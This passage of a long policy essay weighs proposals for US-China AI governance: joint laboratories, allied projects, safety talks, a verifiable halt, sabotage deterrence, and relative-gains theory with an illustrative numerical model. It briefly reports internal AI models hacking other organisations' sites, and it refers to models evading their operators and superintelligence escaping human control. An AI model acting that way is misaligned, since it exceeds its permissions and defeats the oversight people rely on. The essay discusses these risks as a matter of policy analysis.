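He also says that many government facilities protect secrets from foreign states by requiring staff to be citizens, with no close friends or family in hostile countries whom somebody could threaten. A US-Chinese laboratory could not follow this rule, because each government would regard about half the staff as citizens of its main adversary.

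The strength of the objection depends on what one is trying to protect. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, China would already own the joint model and have no reason to steal it. It could still take the training methods home for a secret project, and criminals could steal from a laboratory with loose vetting. But much of what Belfield wants to protect is the lead of the United States and its allies, which Goldstein and Salib intend to give up anyway.

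Admitting only allies would not stop the spying either. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield admits that Fuchs's case raises a worry about any plan to share AI secrets with allies.

### An alliance on the model of the F-35

Belfield models his proposed project on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft for the United States, and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway take part in three tiers. Countries that pay more receive more of the technology, can bid for more of the work and get their aircraft sooner. In the AI version, Washington would make the decisions and consult its partners, who could complain or leave but not outvote it. The main data centres would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies. He puts the F-35's initial cost at $400 billion, roughly what he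 expects the data centres for one very large training run to cost around 2030. He also notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model on them. If that went well, the partnership would grow with each new generation. Chipmakers would eventually sell their newest chips to it first, or only to it, so private developers would have to join or make do with smaller models.

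Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely American government one on seven qualities. He places it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The government project beats it on security. The partnership comes last on feasibility, and private companies come first because they already exist. These ranks are his own judgements, and he did not rank a US-Chinese laboratory. Such a laboratory might well have ranked first on avoiding a race and keeping the peace, so his case for leaving it out rests on the risk of theft and on feasibility. Feasibility is also the weak point of his plan.

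China appears in the last of Belfield's five phases, agreements with adversaries. He thinks it unlikely that Chinese laboratories would join even then, because the risk of theft would be too high. Instead, the partnership would send China evidence that it was hiding nothing, such as edited risk assessments, and might allow inspections. He argues that a large training run is harder to conceal in a project with many members, and that China would fear a surprise attack less if the United States first had to win over its allies and companies. China would not receive the model, and chip controls would still keep it from building an equal one.

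### A club with an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a similar club in much more detail. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. He models the club on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment.

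The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

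MacAskill's reason for leaving China out of the founding group is more practical than Belfield's: he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. He would invite China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group too, partly to make that easier. But the founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision, so China could not block a decision they agreed on even if it bought every share on sale.

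Countries that stayed outside the club but stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of trade in AI. Members would also need protection from the United States, so every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres.

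MacAskill concedes that a project run by the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He prefers a smaller coalition because he thinks governments could actually set it up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and no Security Council to paralyse it. He holds this view tentatively, mainly because nobody has tried such an arrangement, it could be slow and badly run, and it might concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He wants a design ready in case an event suddenly changes what politicians will accept.

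### The case for a national lead

The best-known call for a purely American effort came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. The plan relied on multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, whose orders the Pentagon would give its highest priority. This was more realistic than the name suggests, because buying the companies outright would cost trillions of dollars by Belfield's estimate, and they would fight a seizure in court.

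The commission has since made larger claims about the stakes. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), it wrote that the leader in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy. One of its working groups wrote in *Two Loops* (March 2026) that the contest over AI "will shape the global balance of power for decades". If these claims are right, a half share in OpenSeek would give China a position it might never win by itself.

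The same working group, however, gives a reason not to rely entirely on having the best model. It argues that cheap open models are spreading through China's factories, logistics and robotics, and that this strengthens Chinese industry in ways that a lead on benchmarks does not offset. The commission itself seems to have moved on from the crash programme. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole AI supply chain, but the AI proposals listed by Radio Free Asia do not include a race to AGI. They are security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive uses and a rule requiring chip exporters to prove that their sales to China take no capacity that America needs.

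Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation that found much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. This supports exclusion in one respect, because a country that relies on copying should fall behind once the copying stops. But keeping Chinese engineers out of a laboratory would not prevent distillation, which needs only a model's outputs.

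Supporters of a national lead also have an answer to the charge that racing makes AI dangerous. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds attribute it to Anthropic and many of Washington's technology hawks. AI already helps to build its successors. If it could do so without people, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, the first country to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. Anyone who thinks that step is dangerous will want the United States to approach it slowly, but it can do so without the risk of falling behind only if China slows down too. These hawks therefore want tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and compute. Goldstein and Salib want the same freedom to be careful, but would get it by merging with the competitor.

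### Shares for the rival, but no laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let a rival country invest in AGI development but keep its government out of the laboratory. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, probably in the United States. People, funds and governments everywhere, including in China, could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

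Foreign shareholders would have votes, but not necessarily many. Bostrom sketches three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and would let only citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI buy the shares with more votes. If 99% of the shares carried one vote and 1% carried 1,000, a country that owned a fifth of the company, all in one-vote shares, would collect a fifth of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes. The host government could still ban products, halt development and vet staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

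Bostrom considers this more feasible than a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI, chiefly because much of it already exists. Investors know how company law protects them, while a new treaty organisation would have to earn their trust. Private capital would fund it. The owners and staff of today's AI companies could keep their positions, which gives them less reason to resist, and influential people in many countries would own shares and have reason to defend them against confiscation. He also doubts that a laboratory with international staff could stop spies from stealing a model before it was safe.

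The shareholding scheme is much harder to carry out with China. American regulators can already block foreign investments on security grounds, and Bostrom accepts that investors from rival states might need special waivers. He writes that shareholding is at present "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. He concedes that China might close its laboratories for a jointly run project but not for an American company, and he thinks the chance of both powers closing theirs is remote.

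### A settlement or a postponement

All these plans leave China with its own laboratories, at least at first, and good reason to keep them. According to Belfield, a state that cannot win the race has three choices: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, which could range from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes. Excluding China therefore works only if China accepts American dominance.

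MacAskill's club would have to bargain with China almost at once, because it seeks a monopoly and can't have one unless China stops training frontier models. If China refused, it would lose trade in AI, but it makes its own models and could bear that loss better than almost any other country. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by creating a rival network, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks could coexist, but a second superintelligence project would restart the race that the club was meant to end.

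In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) agrees that the United States should stop autocracies from dominating the world with AI, but argues that a plan must also cover what happens after an American victory. The United States would have to use its advantage without violence, leave its adversaries sovereign and avoid provoking retaliation. She thinks this "may prove impossible", in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of speed. She wants the project to prepare for diplomacy from the start and develop ways to verify an agreement.

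If the lead is not decisive, the outcome depends on how long exclusion can hold China back. For each of two American policies, Goujon and Reynolds estimate how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, including what those firms rent abroad.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
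| Let China rent American compute through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would work very well if Chinese chipmakers kept struggling, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to do for some years. If the chipmakers succeeded, the American advantage would peak around 2027 and then fall below today's level. The policy may also affect whether they succeed. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, is among those who argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance faster. Goujon and Reynolds think Washington will most likely drift between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

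A very fast breakthrough could let the United States avoid bargaining, but if China saw one coming, it would have every reason to act first. Without such a breakthrough, exclusion mostly gives the United States more time and a stronger bargaining position, and a government that wanted to use that position would negotiate while its advantage was near its peak. Belfield would leave agreements with adversaries until last, after the pilot, further generations of chips and the absorption of private laboratories. He expects institutions like the one he proposes to take years or decades to build, and by then the United States might have much less to bargain with.

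## The view that agreements should stop short of joint development

Other researchers want Washington and Beijing to negotiate now, rather than wait as Belfield would, while each country keeps its own laboratories and secrets. Their proposals range from the mildest, in which officials would share information about safety testing, to the harshest, which would rely on each side's ability to wreck the other's data centres.

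### Safety work in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He expects what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government takes the important decisions at home and makes its AI safer when its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

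Talks would still let the two sides share methods of finding dangerous abilities in a model, such as discovering new pathogens or evading its operators. Each side would also learn what the other was doing about such dangers. Otherwise, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned caution to win. He grants that an official who claims to be testing for some danger may be lying, but says a detailed discussion often shows whether the official's government has thought hard about it.

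Some safety methods could also help a rival build stronger models, because working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to create it. Sheehan would accept a small gain in a rival's capabilities, and would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where technical exchanges were too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing.

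The United States would have something to learn too. China requires developers to register and test their models, and Sheehan says it has done so without dramatically slowing innovation. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to findings by the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column.

Sheehan argues that the United States should not offer China chips in exchange for work on AI safety. He says safety is a technical problem that keeps changing, and a government that works on it only as a concession to another country will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away. That makes his plan easier to defend in Washington, but it denies Beijing the looser controls it has repeatedly asked for. OpenSeek, by contrast, would give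 China an equal share of the compute as well as the model.

The official dialogue resembles Sheehan's plan. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Far fewer people can block such exchanges than could block a joint laboratory.

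A defender of pooling would answer that parallel safety work is easy to agree on because it does not limit the race. A rival that tests its models carefully can still win, so the pressure to cut corners remains. The talks might increase that pressure if they revealed that the other side was hardly testing. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient, in which case both governments would have to adapt quickly.

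### Talks about slowing down

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to address the speed of AI development. "Pacing" means slowing development enough for methods of controlling AI to keep up. The think tank saw an opportunity because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that some of their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites.

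It proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI and aligning it with human intentions
- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control

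The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. CCTV also said the United States must first show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met that condition. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of another, while exempting Chinese open models from its testing framework.

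The Center for American Progress considers pacing talks realistic because they require self-interest, not trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably expects such a system to come from a rushing American company. The talks would not require either government to accept a pause in advance. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank notes that Chinese cooperation might remove this objection but acknowledges that Washington might still refuse.

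Later that month the governments agreed on an incident channel and a date for more talks. They did not define a genuine security threat, promise to publish safety research or issue a joint presidential statement on loss of control. The AI passages in their two lists of results contain nothing about pacing. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments adopted parts of the plan that do not affect the speed of development, which is weak evidence that they would agree to slow down.

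### A halt that both sides could check

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, want to stop frontier development. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control and probably to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

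The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval, under monitoring and by methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
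| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum, to train its R1 model, which came out ten months before the draft. The cluster rule helps enforce the training rule. Sixteen H100 chips running at their full rated speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not quickly break the ban with a cluster too small to be monitored.

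A limit on operations would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a system that once took 27 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Governments would enforce this ban partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

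The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council. Both would have to approve its decisions, and either could veto the technical body that ran the inspections. Member states would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and use their own intelligence agencies to check on one another. They would pressure countries outside the agreement through export controls and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

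Scher and colleagues say that the political will for a halt does not exist. They write that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They also admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They do not claim that a halt would be easier to negotiate than a joint laboratory. They prefer it because nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and joint ownership would not change that. They hope that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop, and that governments could start with transparency measures and tighten the rules in stages.

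Even so, a halt would avoid some of the hardest parts of pooling. The two countries would not have to exchange weights or training methods, or agree on who ran a shared laboratory. Inspection would also be simpler, because any very large training run would violate the treaty. Goldstein and Salib's plan would instead require each government to know whether the other had a secret model better than the shared one.

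Goldstein and Salib would answer that a halt gives up the wealth and medical advances that a joint laboratory would let both countries keep. The MIRI draft reduces this loss by letting people keep using today's models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but it still gives up whatever more capable general models would add.

A halt would also make successful cheating more valuable. Once everyone else had stopped, a secret project could take the lead with a model only somewhat better than those already in use. If a joint laboratory were advancing at full speed, the secret project would have to overtake it.

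The argument from wealth is weaker if a government cares more about its rival's gains than its own. Under a halt, China would receive neither American methods nor a better model. An American president who feared a stronger China might therefore find it easier to give up future growth than to share it. Pooling could also follow a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be "a globally-monitored AI development project", though they don't specify who would own it.

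### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain one another without signing anything. They say any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence, perhaps by hacking the rival's data centres and, as a last resort, by bombing them. If every state knew this, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

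They consider MAIM easier to achieve than an agreement because it can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They dismiss voluntary pauses as toothless and count a CERN-style consortium as a strategy that seeks a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the means of sabotage already exist. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and spies and military hackers already study their rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states threaten sabotage mainly over fully automated AI research.

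Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could start small and increase, which would push a rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on defences. David Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, objects that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Deterrence depends heavily on which estimate is right, because a state needs time to detect the danger and sabotage the project.

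The arrangement also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Brundage's project begins by building data centres that even the most capable states could not break into. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, so the first step of a pooling plan could provoke an attack from states outside it.

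Only the crudest form of MAIM needs little agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that more stable versions include verification and enforcement, and they want governments to discuss which activities would trigger sabotage and how severe it would be. Without such talks, a government might mistake a routine training run for a bid for dominance. But with verification, Washington and Beijing would have many of the same disputes over inspections as under a treaty. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a halt, though they favour a halt and the ratings are their own judgements.

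The objection about wealth also applies here. If threats of sabotage stop the United States and China from building superintelligence, both lose its benefits, as they would under a treaty. If the threats fail, the race continues, with each side preparing to attack the other's data centres. A joint laboratory would give the two countries much less reason to attack each other's work, although Russia or another excluded power might still want to attack the laboratory.

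Deterrence could, however, make pooling more attractive to the leading state. If a president believed China would wreck any American attempt to dominate through AI, he could no longer hope to win the race, so he would give up less by sharing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves foresee a later project under multilateral supervision, with shared benefits. But the threat would make pooling more attractive only if American leaders believed it, and in November Bessent was still insisting on an American lead.

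## Would the leading state gain by sharing its lead?

Bessent treats the American lead as a defence in itself. If he is right, a joint laboratory could make both countries richer and still be a bad deal for the United States, because China would gain more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, where a state may judge an agreement by its gains compared with its rival's rather than by its total gains.

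### When a rival's gain matters

The modern debate began with Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which answered scholars who had used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that selfish states could cooperate without a world government. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both play honestly. Repeating the game can make honesty the better choice, because a player can punish cheating in one round by cheating in the next. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, gives an example in which two honest players lose three points each over three rounds, while two cheats lose 15 each.

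Grieco objected that the players in this game care only about their own scores. States have to protect themselves, he argued, so they are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", in a passage quoted by the Open University. Kenneth Waltz, another realist, wrote that even large gains for both sides will not bring states to cooperate while each worries about how the other will use its new strength.

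Rivals can cooperate even when they worry about who gains more, as the enormous trade between the United States and China shows. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains how, using a model of two states that can first do business and later fight. When the expected losses from war are low enough that a stronger state would use its advantage to attack, each state must care about the other's gains, and cooperation fails. When the expected losses are too high for that, the same two states, with the same goals, can accept a deal that favours one of them. Relative gains therefore block cooperation mainly when a state could later turn them into force.

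Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so each side should worry less about the other's gains. Frontier AI is an exception only if it could undo that protection, for example by letting one country find and disable the other's missiles. Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory because they fear something like this. But by Powell's logic, the same danger also gives the leading state its best reason to refuse one.

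The number of states also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) recounts Grieco's reply that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal's further proof, which did not depend on those assumptions. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, since no third country has developers to match the American and Chinese ones. The leader could much more easily accept a partnership with allies, such as Belfield's, because it has little reason to fear that Britain or the Netherlands will use a better model against it.

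### Why an equal share is hard to promise

James Fearon of Stanford University argued that relative gains are really a commitment problem. His *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) sets out two conditions that must both hold before they can block a deal that would benefit both sides:

- The states cannot bind themselves not to use a relative gain to extract more from each other later.
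- They cannot divide the gains in a way that leaves their relative power as it was.

Fearon thought realists had not explained why states should so often fail to find a suitable way to divide the gains from cooperation. If a trade deal favours one country too much, negotiators can adjust the tariffs. A joint laboratory could similarly keep America's advantage by giving each country computing time in proportion to the chips it contributed. But a model's weights cannot be divided this way. China, several months behind, would draw level on the day it received them, whatever its share of the chips.

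Fearon's earlier paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), examines bargains over sources of power. One example is Stalin's demand in 1939 for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Fearon argues that such a bargain can succeed if the states can transfer power in small pieces and keep adjusting, but that it fails when even the smallest possible transfer sharply improves one side's military prospects. Brundage's small first commitments of compute would meet this condition, but pooling technical secrets might not.

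The leading state also can't rely on the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. If China used the joint laboratory's methods to build superintelligence in secret, the United States might likewise be unable to retaliate.

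A lasting agreement is also harder to negotiate. Fearon (1998) argues that the more states value the future, the longer they will hold out for good terms, since they expect to live with the result. The terms of a joint laboratory for superintelligence might be permanent. In talks among many states, however, a country that holds out risks the others signing without it. France and Germany used that threat against Britain when they negotiated the Single European Act in the 1980s. The United States could also threaten China with an allied project, but the threat works best against states whose participation isn't essential, and no agreement can end the race without China.

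The same theory also contains an argument for sharing. A state in decline may attack while it still can, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. What it fears, Fearon writes, is the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. Let *q*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and *q*₂ its chance from the next period on. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of war, measured so that everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that states give to each period compared with the one before. The declining state does best to attack at once if

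δ*q*₂ − *q*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose a breakthrough in AI would raise the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.31 and the right side 0.01*c*, so the trailing state should attack unless war would cost it more than 31 times the value of holding everything in dispute for one period. Holding it all for ever is worth only 10 times as much as holding it for one period. A nuclear war might well cost more than 31 times as much, which gives some hope that even so large a shift would not lead to one. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind all the commitment problems Fearon described. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant just before one state develops it.

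Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. European powers used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. OpenSeek would be compensation on a very large scale. But the remedy works only if states can reliably transfer the sources of power, and an equal share in a laboratory on another state's territory may not be reliable enough.

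### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose the leading state values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value to the leading state |
|---|---|
| It wins the race alone | 100 |
| The two states share the result equally | 40 |
| The rival wins | −100 |
| Both lose control of AI | −500 |

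Racing carries a risk *r* of loss of control. Pooling halves the risk to *r*/2, because the two states no longer hurry each other. If AI stays under control, the leader wins the race with probability *p*. The expected values are then:

- Racing: (1 − *r*)(200*p* − 100) − 500*r*
- Pooling: 40(1 − *r*/2) − 500(*r*/2) = 40 − 270*r*

The leader should prefer pooling when

*r* > (200*p* − 140) / (200*p* + 130)

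A leader with a 50% to 70% chance of winning should pool even if racing carries no risk of losing control. At 80%, it should pool only if it thinks that risk is above about 7%, and at 95%, only if it thinks the risk is above about 16%. A leader certain of winning should pool if it thinks the risk is above about 18%.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival keeps its word. Let *d* be the chance that it cheats and wins as a result, which the leader values at −100, as before. Pooling is then worth (1 − *r*/2)(40 − 140*d*) − 250*r*. With a 10% risk of losing control and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 4 and pooling is worth 13 − 133*d*. Pooling is better only if *d* is under about 7%, so a president would have to be about 93% sure that China would not win by cheating. He could be less sure that China wasn't cheating at all, because a secret programme that never catches up does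 him little harm.

The leader's tolerance for cheating depends heavily on the other numbers. If the risk of losing control were 20% instead of 10%, the same leader could accept a *d* of up to 30%. If the risk stayed at 10% but the race were even, it could accept 47%. A leader that is more worried about losing control, or less sure of winning, can therefore accept less reliable inspections.

The result depends heavily on the value of 40 for an equal share. Zero is halfway between victory and defeat, so the 40 reflects an assumption that peace and shared benefits are worth something extra. A president who cared only about being ahead of China would set the value at zero, while one who expected enough wealth for everybody might set it at 70. The table shows how high the risk of losing control must be before each of them should pool.

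| Leader's chance of winning | Equal share worth 0 | Equal share worth 40 | Equal share worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all | None needed | None needed |
| 80% | 19% | 7% | None needed |
| 95% | 26% | 16% | 7% |

The assumption that pooling halves the danger matters at least as much. If pooling did not reduce the danger at all, *r* would drop out of the comparison, and the leader should pool only if its chance of winning were below 70%, however dangerous AI was. Fear of AI is therefore a reason to share only if the leader believes sharing makes AI safer. If pooling cut the risk by a quarter, a leader with an 80% chance of winning should pool only if the risk were above about 13%. The result also depends heavily on the value of −500 assigned to losing control. If a president with the same chance of winning thought losing control no worse than losing to China, at −100, the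 threshold would be 22% if pooling halved the risk.

The model also treats *r* as the same for every leader, although one with a long lead could go more slowly and still stay ahead, which would make racing less dangerous. That strengthens the case against pooling for a state that is far ahead. The model also leaves out war, which strengthens the case for pooling. With a 5% risk of losing control and an 80% chance of winning, racing scores slightly better than pooling, by 32 to 26.5. An additional chance of just over 1% that racing leads to a war as bad as losing control would reverse that result.

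Finally, the leading state might get much of the safety without sharing anything if its rival is not really racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and wrote that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of China to resist regulation. The Economist has since reported that Chinese laboratories are as intent on superintelligence as American ones. This weakens the argument, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing mostly about the Chinese government. If they are still right about the government, Washington could reduce the danger by restraining its own companies.

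### What Washington does with its lead now

American policy has gone the other way since 2022. In September of that year Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In fields such as advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is about as plain a statement of concern for relative gains as a government ever makes. The export controls on chips followed within weeks:

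- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. The rules also reached foreign companies that used American technology.
- **October 2023.** It changed the performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones.
- **December 2024.** It restricted more chipmaking tools and advanced memory, and blacklisted many more Chinese companies.
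- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled exports of AI chips to most of the world, partly to stop China getting them through other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.
- **April 2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for 25%.
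- **November 2026.** A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not have allowed the sales of 2025. The administration gave up a little of its advantage for money, and it asked for no limits on Chinese AI in return. So it was willing to trade away at least a small part of its lead. The rule of November 2026 suggests that it would now demand more in return.

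People disagree about how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) presents them as a failure because DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models despite them. It puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and says China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. But R1's success does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might then have become a closer competitor. Clark is not neutral, since his company supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in 2024, telling an interviewer that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

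Judging by the figures, the controls seem so far to have set Chinese developers back by months, and to have limited more severely how many users they can serve and how many experiments they can run. China still has far less compute than the United States, but its best models did not fall steadily further behind as Washington tightened the rules. Smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation help to explain why. The new rule is aimed at the rented chips, and Moonshot's fear of slower releases without them is probably the best evidence that they matter.

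Export controls raise *p*, the United States' chance of winning in the illustration. They strengthen its bargaining position but make it less inclined to bargain. If they raised *p* from 80% to 95%, pooling would become worthwhile only at a risk of losing control more than twice as high. Export controls may also make war more likely. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have.

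### Two earlier leaders

The United States faced this choice over the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Britain started work on a bomb early in the Second World War and then sent many of its scientists to join the Manhattan Project, under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill made at Quebec in 1943. The next year the two men agreed in private that their countries would go on working together after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died in April 1945. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of these promises, passed the Atomic Energy Act. It banned the exchange of information with all other countries, including Britain, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

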